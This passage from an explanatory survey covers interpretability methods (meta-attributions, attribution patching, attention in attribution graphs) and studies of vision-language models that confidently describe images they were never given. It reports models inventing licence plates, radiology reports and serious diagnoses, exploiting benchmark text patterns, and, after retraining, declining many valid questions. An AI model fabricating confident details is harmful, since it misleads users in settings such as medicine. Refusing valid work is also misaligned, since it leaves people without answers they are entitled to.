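The user may already have a preferred attribution method and want to know which interactions lie behind its scores. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, offer a way to split any first-order score into contributions from the other features. Let $\phi_i(S)$ be the score of feature $i$ when only the features in $S$ are present. They keep feature $i$ present, restore the other features, and use Shapley values to divide the resulting change in its score among them. With $d$ features, the influence of feature $j$ on the score of feature $i$ is

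$$\varphi_{j \to i} = \sum_{S \not\ni i,j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\big[\phi_i(S \cup \{i,j\}) - \phi_i(S \cup \{i\})\big]$$

The feature's own effect, $\varphi_{i \to i}$, is its score when every other feature is masked. This effect and the influences of the other features add up to the original score. With two features, $\varphi_{2 \to 1}$ is the change in feature 1's score when feature 2 is restored.

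For "not bad", the Shapley values were 1.25 for "not" and −0.25 for "bad". The metagame splits the 1.25 into −0.5 for "not" alone and 1.75 from the presence of "bad". It splits the −0.25 into −2 for "bad" alone and 1.75 from the presence of "not". The split shows that "bad" is strongly negative by itself and that combining the two words changes the result.

Baniecki and colleagues compare methods on $f = x_1 + x_1 x_2^2$, in which $x_1$ has an effect of its own and also interacts with $x_2$. The table gives the results at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, where the output is 2.

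| Method | Own effect of x₁ | Own effect of x₂ | x₂ on the score of x₁ | x₁ on the score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.11 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 2 |
| Metagame with Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Metagame with Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Metagame with gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Unlike Integrated Hessians, the metagame correctly gives $x_2$ no effect of its own. This supports the claim that the metagame separates individual effects from interactions. The last row shows that it also keeps the faults of the method it starts from. Gradient times input counts the interaction three times, once for $x_1$ and twice for $x_2$, and the metagame preserves that total.

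The claim that the method reveals the direction of an interaction is weaker. With Shapley values, the influence is always equal in both directions, and each influence is half of the Shapley–Taylor index, an existing measure without direction. With Integrated Gradients, the directions differ in this example because it gives more credit to a feature with a higher exponent. If both features can only be 0 or 1, $x_1 x_2^2$ and $x_1 x_2$ have identical outputs, but Integrated Gradients gives influences of 1/3 and 2/3 for the first and 1/2 and 1/2 for the second. The direction describes how one feature changes another's score under a chosen method, and isn't evidence that one word acts on the other inside the model.

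Like Integrated Hessians, the metagame can misrepresent groups of three. For $x_1x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), the version with Shapley values gives 1/6 to each of the six directed pairs.

The evidence from language models is thin. Baniecki and colleagues applied the metagame to AttnLRP, a method that passes relevance backwards through a transformer, and tested it on Gemma 3 models with 21 prompts. They labelled pairs of words that they expected to interact, such as "not" and "bad", and checked how highly each method ranked them. The metagame recovered the pairs at a higher rate than AttnLRP alone. But they scored each pair under AttnLRP by the absolute value of the sum of its two signed scores, so pairs with opposite signs ranked low. They chose this deliberately because a first-order method misses the interaction in such pairs, but it also makes the baseline easier to beat. The labels record what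 people expect, which may differ from what the model uses. Baniecki and colleagues call the analysis a qualitative showcase and note that a rigorous comparison would need tests of faithfulness.

In larger tests on models that match images with text, they combined four labelled photographs into a grid and measured how much of an explanation linked each object's name to the right photograph. With all four names in the text, three first-order methods scored 0.25 on CLIP, the same as guessing. The metagame versions scored between 0.84 and 0.90. Much of that gain was inevitable, because a first-order method produces a single heatmap, which can't link different words to different photographs. Two existing pairwise methods scored 0.79 and 0.86, so the improvement over them was modest. Changing how they masked words moved the scores by at most 0.05, but this doesn't show whether masking matters for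 generated text.

### Attribution patching

The components inside a model can also be treated as features. A transformer has attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text, and layers of neurons, which process each position separately. Researchers use activation patching to find out which components matter for a behaviour. They run the model on a prompt such as "City: Barcelona, Country:" and replace one component's activation with its value from a run on "City: Beijing, Country:". The change in the model's score for "Spain" measures the component's effect.

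Each measurement takes a separate run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda had proposed earlier, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If $a$ is a component's activation on the original prompt, $a'$ its activation on the other prompt and $L$ the score, the estimate is

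$$(a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

This is gradient times input applied to a component instead of a word, with the second prompt as the baseline. It has the same weakness when the output curves between the two activations.

Attention is a common source of such errors. A head weights each position by applying a softmax to scores, which flattens out when one position has nearly all the weight. Suppose there are two positions and the first scores 8 higher than the second, so its weight is 0.9997. Patching lowers the difference by 10, to −2, and the weight falls to 0.12. The gradient at the original activation is 0.0003, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.003 instead of 0.88. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching missed many important components for this reason, especially the queries and keys from which a head calculates its scores.

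Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax exactly with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example, it would start from the true fall of 0.88. Doing this for all the queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

A component can also go undetected when it raises the score directly but lowers it almost as much through a later layer. If the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, the total is 0.5, but a 10% error that makes the indirect effect −4.95 cuts the estimated total to 0.05. AtP\* addresses this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. If a model has ten layers and the indirect effect passes through one of them, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 5, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other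 eight gives 0.05. AtP\* divides the sum of these estimates by nine, which gives 0.6. This isn't meant to be exact, but it ranks the component high enough to be measured properly.

Kramár and colleagues tested these changes on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They compared methods by the total computation needed to find and verify the components with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching beat every other approximation they tried, and AtP\* generally did better still. For attention components, most of the improvement came from the correction for attention. Blocking layers helped on single prompts, but less when they averaged over many, because the cancellations varied from prompt to prompt. They used only a few prompt pairs because checking every component exactly takes so much computation. AtP\* can still miss components, so they also provide a statistical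 test that patches random sets of the remaining components and puts an upper limit on the effects AtP\* may have missed.

Gradient estimates still have large errors in newer models. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) compares each component's true effect with its gradient estimate. In a small example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. On a single prompt, the errors of many components had the same sign, and each component's error tended to recur on other prompts for the same task.

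These regularities make the errors partly correctable. On a single prompt, Zhang and colleagues measure a small sample of components exactly, take the median error of the sample's estimates and add it to all the unmeasured estimates. They use their remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this cut the average error by 17% to 26% across three tasks, compared with using every exact measurement on the components with the largest estimates. For average effects over many factual prompts, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error by 75% to 79%.

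Correcting the gradient only brings the estimate closer to the result of activation patching, which changes one component at a time. If two heads do the same job, patching either one may have no effect, just as deleting "superb" had no effect while "excellent" remained. Zhang and colleagues therefore caution that accurate estimates for individual components may not predict the effect of patching several together.

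### Fixed attention in attribution graphs

In 2025, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a language model answers a single prompt. The method replaces the model's neuron layers with a trained substitute whose units, called features, are easier to interpret than neurons. Each arrow in the graph shows how much one active feature adds to the input of another.

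Attention makes it hard to write these influences as a sum. If $A_k$ is the weight a head gives to position $k$, and $v_k$ is the information it reads there, the head's output is

$$\sum_k A_k\, v_k$$

The features in the text affect both the attention weights $A_k$ and the value vectors $v_k$, so the head's output contains products of features. *Circuit Tracing* therefore fixes the attention weights and the normalisation layers' scaling factors at their values on the prompt. The head's output is then linear in $v_k$, and the arrows into a feature add up to its input, apart from constants and whatever the substitute fails to reproduce.

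The graph then shows what a head moved but not why the head read from that position, a limitation that *Circuit Tracing* acknowledges. Suppose a head gives a name an attention weight of 0.9 and reads a value of 2 from it, contributing 1.8. If removing a feature halves the value, the graph predicts that the contribution will fall to 0.9. But if the same feature also made the head attend to the name, the weight might drop to 0.1, and the contribution would then fall to 0.1. The omission matters most when the main step is choosing the right position, as when a model has to find an earlier mention of a name and copy what followed it.

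Anthropic's later work, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explains the attention scores themselves by scoring pairs of features. Before the softmax, the score between a reading position $q$ and a source position $k$ is a product of the two positions' activations, $x_q^\top W x_k$, where $W$ comes from the head's weights. If each activation is a sum of feature directions, $x_q = \sum_i a_i u_i$ and $x_k = \sum_j b_j w_j$, then

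$$x_q^\top W x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, \big(u_i^\top W w_j\big)$$

Each term pairs one feature at the reading position with one at the source. For example, a feature meaning "looking for a surname" might combine with one meaning "this is a surname", and neither would contribute to this term without the other. This pairwise explanation follows directly from the architecture, so there is no need to search for the interactions or choose a path from a baseline. However, it explains only the scores, which the softmax then turns into weights. A pair that raises the lead from 8 to 9 gets credit for a full point, although the weight hardly changes.

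### Interactions between attention heads

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took three layers (96 heads) at a time and switched off 5,000 random sets of heads. For each set, they measured the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. They then used the fitted interactions to choose which heads to keep and tested the reduced models on the remaining 111 questions.

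The models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned with Lasso, for early, middle and late layers. They were also more accurate than the best of 5,000 random selections of the same size. Each test question is worth 0.9 percentage points, so small differences in accuracy could be due to chance. The experiment also covers only one subject and one model. Still, the result suggests that scoring heads separately loses information that matters when removing many heads together.

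Interactions accounted for more of the variation in later layers, particularly interactions between heads in the same layer. Those heads don't receive each other's output, so their interactions must arise where the model combines or processes their results. Part of the effect may come from the experiment itself, because Butler and colleagues scaled up a layer's combined output to compensate for the heads they switched off. If 16 of 32 heads remained, they doubled it. Each head's contribution therefore depended on how many others in its layer were active, which creates an interaction even if the rest of the model is linear. They applied the same scaling to early layers, where the interactions were weaker, so the scaling probably doesn't explain the whole increase with depth.

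## Confident answers to missing images and meaningless questions, 2018–2026

Input reduction shortened the question but left the paragraph or image intact. Researchers have also kept the whole question and removed the paragraph or image it refers to. Many models still answer, often correctly, and some describe details of an image they were not given.

### Missing premises and unanswerable questions

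Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on SNLI hypotheses without their premises. Entailment is a relation between the two sentences, so the classifier had nothing to compare each hypothesis with. It was still right about 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses left clues, such as using "nobody" and "no" mostly in contradictions. Like the sparse pixels that predict CIFAR-10 classes, these clues are real patterns in the dataset that have little to do with the task.

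Every question in the original SQuAD dataset had an answer in its paragraph, so a model could do well by selecting the most plausible span without checking that it answered the question. In *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang added over 50,000 questions that were unanswerable from their paragraphs, which crowd workers had written to resemble answerable ones. A strong system that had an F1 score of 86 on the original dataset scored 66 on the new one, SQuAD 2.0.

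### Descriptions of images that were never there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions about images to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several variants, without attaching any image. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number and a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 wrote a radiology report on a chest X-ray, reporting no abnormality.

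Asadi and colleagues call this mirage reasoning. They distinguish it from hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an input that exists.

The rate of confident answers about missing images depends heavily on the prompt. When the prompt told models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in benchmark tests, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. Models detected missing images more often in the companies' own chat interfaces, but adding a line that said the message had one attachment removed most of that advantage. The 60% figure is more informative because it covers models that invented an image unprompted, which is less excusable than believing a false statement about attachments.

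GPT-5 graded the responses, counting each one as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed some uncertainty. The study therefore measured the models' tone rather than their confidence.

### Probability, stated certainty and tone

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, including an electrocardiogram and a photograph of a mole, without supplying the images. They repeated each request 200 times, changing only the random seed. The diagnoses varied, and serious ones such as heart attacks, melanoma and carcinoma were common. In total, the model diagnosed illness more often than it answered "normal", though the request for a "final diagnosis" may have encouraged this.

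Suppose a model diagnoses melanoma in 40% of runs, a harmless mole in 35% and eczema in 25%. Each response can sound certain, although the probability of the model's most common answer is only 0.4. But if the model first writes that the mole has an irregular black border, the probability of "melanoma" after that sentence may be close to 1. Confidence would then be high if measured at the final word, but not if measured over repeated runs.

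The certainty a model states can differ from the confidence its tone suggests. The stronger models in ConfidenceBench stated chance-level probabilities on questions they could not answer, so a model may be able to report that it is guessing but not say so in an ordinary reply. Mirage reasoning shows that an assured tone is poor evidence of a good answer, but provides only indirect evidence about the model's confidence.

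### Benchmark scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues measured how much benchmarks depend on their images by dividing each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. On average, the four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical ones towards the top.

This ratio doesn't correct for guessing. The study used a version of VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, with yes/no answers. A model with 70% accuracy with the images would get about 50% without them by guessing at random, and so keep 71% of its accuracy.

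The next table gives results for three multiple-choice benchmarks: MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MMMU-Pro (academic subjects). The accuracies without images were calculated from the number of questions each model answered correctly. Random guessing would score 20% on the first two benchmarks and 25% on MMMU-Pro.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | With images, cleaned benchmark |
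|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
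| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |

All the models did better than chance without images. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points when they were added, which contradicts Asadi and colleagues' claim that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them.

The last column comes from their proposed remedy, B-Clean, which removes every question any of the three models answered correctly without its image. It removed 74% to 77% of each benchmark and changed the ranking of the models on two of the three benchmarks. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions.

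The cleaning also keeps questions that the models guess wrong from the text alone. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored below chance on the cleaned MicroVQA, and it makes the low scores a poor estimate of how well the models read images. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

A correct answer without an image also doesn't show that the model ignores the image when it has one. Removing the image is a leave-one-out test, and it fails in the same way as it did for "superb" and "excellent". If the question and the image are each enough to determine the answer, removing either one doesn't change it. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images.

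Their chest X-ray experiment is the clearest evidence that the questions contain clues to the answers. They took Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't process images, and trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark for chest X-rays. On the held-out test set, it scored higher than every frontier model in their comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that could resemble the reference ones. The result shows that a model can get the top score on this benchmark without being able to read an X-ray. It is little evidence of relative medical skill, because the model had an advantage over the radiologists from learning the benchmark's patterns in training.

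### Worse scores when told to guess

Benchmark designers often screen questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving out the image without telling the model. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks in the table when it was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without the warning in 23 subjects, lower in 5 and the same in 2.

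They suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but when it isn't told that the image is missing, it acts as if it had one and draws on additional patterns in the benchmark. The difference could have a simpler cause, since the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, and changes of wording alone can affect scores. In a separate test, naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy. The evidence is stronger for the practical conclusion that screening questions by asking a model to guess can miss some it can answer without the image.

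### Signs of mirage reasoning inside the model

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal sign of mirage reasoning while the image was present, using two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and grounded if the model said it could not answer or was uncertain without the image.

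They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict the label from the model's activations. To stop the probes from relying on a question's topic, they used pairs of paraphrases about the same image that had different labels. On VQA-RAD, linear probes reached 75% accuracy for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier given only the words of the responses reached 62% and 59%.

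A second kind of probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, reached 97% and 96%. Those figures are less impressive than they look because the label depends on whether the two responses match, and the difference in activations will tend to be small when they do. The labels also have the leave-one-out problem, since a model might use the image and still give the answer it would have given without it.

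Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that two mechanisms produce mirages. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. To measure the help available from the text, they compared the log-probability of the correct answer $a^*$ given the question $Q$ with its log-probability given only "What is the answer?", written $Q_\varnothing$:

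$$\text{PHI}(Q) = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\varnothing)$$

For Ovis, the question text raised the log-probability of the correct answer by an average of 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, a factor of about 3.3 in probability. On VQA-RAD it lowered the log-probability by 0.41, a factor of about 0.66. Mirage-like responses were still common on VQA-RAD, and the probes worked best there. Ben-Levi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was relying on an imagined image.

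Another test in the paper gives the idea less support. If the two mechanisms interfere with each other, probes should improve when trained separately on questions that people need the image to answer and questions that they can answer without it. The separate probes scored only 58% to 61%. The paper presents the two mechanisms as a hypothesis that must be tested by changing the activations directly.

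### What the training loss leaves open

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, argue that ordinary training allows mirages for two reasons. The first concerns how little a model loses by ignoring the image. Let $A$ be the answer, $Q$ the question and $V$ the image. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher cross-entropy than the best model overall by

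$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and $I$ is the information the image adds once the question is known. Suppose an X-ray always settles whether a bone is broken, and the answer is "no" for 90% of such questions. A model that ignores the X-ray and always gives "no" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.33, compared with 0 for a model that reads it perfectly. If 99% of the answers are "no", the gap shrinks to 0.06. Reading the X-ray still lowers the loss, but only slightly, and the language model starts out good at predicting answers from text.

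The strength of this argument depends on the data. In the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues studied, images raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 points. Where the gain is 77 points, ordinary training should strongly favour a model that uses the image.

Their second reason applies even to a model that perfectly recognises the contents of every image. The training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so the loss does not constrain the model's response to them. Feng and colleagues gave the same explanation for confidence on one-word questions, and it also applies to noise images. The theorem about distant inputs to ReLU networks does not apply here, because a blank image has ordinary pixel values and transformers usually normalise their activations.

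Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images $v$ that usually accompany such a question:

$$p(a \mid q, \varnothing) = \int p(a \mid q, v)\, \hat{p}(v \mid q)\, dv$$

The paper then approximates the average by the answer for the single most likely image. The two can differ a lot. If 70% of the X-rays that accompany a question show a fracture, the average gives "fracture" a probability of 0.7, a reasonable guess. Choosing the most likely X-ray gives a probability near 1, and a description to go with it. The formula is an assumption about what models do, and the paper doesn't test it directly.

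### Training models to decline

The proposed remedy, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the layer between the image network and the language model to match each question with its correct image rather than with four wrong choices. The second pairs every training question in turn with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same domain and a wrong image from another domain. The model learns to answer when the image is correct and decline otherwise.

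Ahmed and colleagues tested ten open models, some with several random seeds, on 1,000 held-out questions. The share of invalid images that a model treated as valid fell in all 15 runs, from 45–88% to 3–18%. The table gives averages over four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image and response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image, treated as valid | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image from another domain, treated as valid | 23.7% | 3.5% |
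| Wrong image from the same domain, treated as valid | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image, declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The models therefore still have trouble when a question about a chest X-ray is paired with the wrong chest X-ray. The improved models also decline more valid questions, between 3.5% and 25.0% of them across the four runs. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, treated only 2.9% of invalid images as valid but declined 44.3% of the correct ones, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

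Retraining Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different subsets of the examples helps identify the cause. On a separate development set, the original model treated 44.7% of invalid images as valid. Fine-tuning it on correct images alone raised this rate to 96.4%, so ordinary training on answerable questions can make the fault much worse. Adding blank images to the training eliminated mirages on blanks, but the rate was still 91.6% on both kinds of wrong image. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable text questions left the overall rate at 77.3%. Training on all four cases reduced it to 6.1%.

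These results support the argument about missing training cases much better than the argument about the small gap in loss. The first stage, which addresses that gap, raised the rate from 45.0% to 72.6% when used alone. Ahmed and colleagues prove that a related contrast excludes models that ignore the image, but training with that contrast left the rate near its original level. The second stage alone produced the 6.1% result.

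Wrong images chosen at random worked as well as the planned mixture of domains. For text, however, Feng and colleagues had found that training on random fragments didn't help. A random photograph is perhaps a good example of a mismatched image, but a randomly shortened question may not resemble the fragments that a search finds.

The training transferred to MMStar, a benchmark it hadn't used, where the mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with almost no change in accuracy. Another model graded the responses, and human annotators disagreed with about four in ten of its mirage verdicts in a sample, so both rates are probably too high.

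### Scoring that rewards guessing

Missing examples explain why a model has not learned to decline, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that benchmark scoring can discourage it further. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would average 0.1 points by answering and none by declining, so always guessing gives it a higher expected score.

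They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the question and subtracting points for errors:

$$\text{penalty for a wrong answer} = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

With a confidence target of 0.75, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should decline. At 90%, the expected score rises to 0.6, so it should answer. An image classifier learned to abstain with rewards of +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which correspond to a target of 0.8.

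This account is more about how a model answers than about the probabilities it assigns. A model could give its answer a probability of only 10% and still sound assured, because hedging brought no reward. The account fits mirages well, since a benchmark gives full marks for a correct answer even when the image is missing, and none for pointing out that it is missing. But it doesn't explain why image classifiers confidently labelled noise, because those networks had no option to decline.

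*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should not answer outright, such as those with unknown answers, missing information or false premises. Training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the main focus of such training. The incentive account would predict this drop if the training rewards only correct final answers. A carefully written system prompt increased abstention, but the paper doesn't present it as a solution.

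### Questions that make no sense

*BullshitBench v2*, published by Peter Gostev under the user name petergpt, contains 100 questions that use real terminology in meaningless ways. Forty are about software, and 15 each are about finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions use 13 techniques, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a real mechanism where it doesn't belong. One legal question is about the "fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution.

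Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each give every response a 2 if it clearly rejects the premise, a 1 if it raises problems but still engages with the premise, and a 0 if it treats the nonsense as valid. The final score is the average of the three grades.

Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, reports that across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the share of questions clearly rejected ranged from 2% for GPT-4o mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qwen 3.5 reached 78% and GPT-5.4 reached 48%. By May 2026 the repository listed 156 combinations. Its newest entry, the chat version of GPT-5.5, clearly rejected 34 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27.

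Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent analysis of 8,000 responses, makes the main criticism, arguing that the grading rewards a blunt style of refusal as well as the ability to notice nonsense. A response that recognises an invented term as a metaphor and then answers helpfully scores 0. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, noted that "fiduciary intensity" was not a standard legal term, but offered a definition and built a scoring system around it, and all three judges gave it 0. A search for set phrases found explicit wording of this kind in about 6% of the responses with the lowest grade.

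The criticism affects the meaning of the scores more than the ranking. When Ashita Orbis raised those responses from 0 to 1, Anthropic's average went from 1.352 to 1.364, OpenAI's from 0.769 to 0.782 and DeepSeek's from 0.428 to 0.483. There is also a good case for the strict rule, as the critique acknowledges, because a user given a detailed scoring system for an imaginary legal quantity may well use it.

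A more serious limitation is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question would score perfectly. Rejecting too much is a risk, since Ahmed and colleagues' model with the fewest mirages also declined 44% of valid images. Without sensible questions of similar difficulty, the benchmark can't show how much of a high score comes from judgement rather than a general tendency to object.

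Arena found that more reasoning often did not help and lowered the rejection rate in several model families. Ashita Orbis compared 25 pairs of settings and found that reasoning raised the score in 8, lowered it in 11 and made little difference in 6. It attributes part of the decline to length, because models other than Claude tended to write longer answers after reasoning, and an objection can be harder to notice in a long answer. The grading may therefore exaggerate the harm, but AbstentionBench found a similar effect with different questions and grading, so the grading is probably not the only cause.

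### Changes with scale and newer models

Larger models in the same family can be better at recognizing invalid images. Before any special training, Qwen2.5-VL treated 45.0% of Ahmed and colleagues' invalid images as valid at 7 billion parameters, 38.6% at 32 billion and 28.1% at 72 billion. TIDE reduced the 7-billion model's rate by more than the tenfold increase in size did. AbstentionBench, however, found that scale made little difference to abstention on text.

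Progress between model generations has been uneven. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that before the third quarter of 2025, models from every company accepted nonsensical prompts at least half the time. According to Arena, the share of clear rejections then rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's models rose from 12% for GPT-4o to 48% for GPT-5.4. Google's rose from 15% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 48% for Gemini 3 Pro, then fell to 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Arena concludes that companies can train this ability directly. That is plausible because the ability depends so little on general capability, but the companies haven't published enough about their training methods to confirm it.

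A model that handles one kind of meaningless input better may still fail on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly rejected more than 70% of the nonsensical questions, yet it was among the models that described missing images in Asadi and colleagues' tests. It identified a missing microscope slide as heart muscle and described branching fibres. Some newer models in that study had higher mirage rates than their predecessors.
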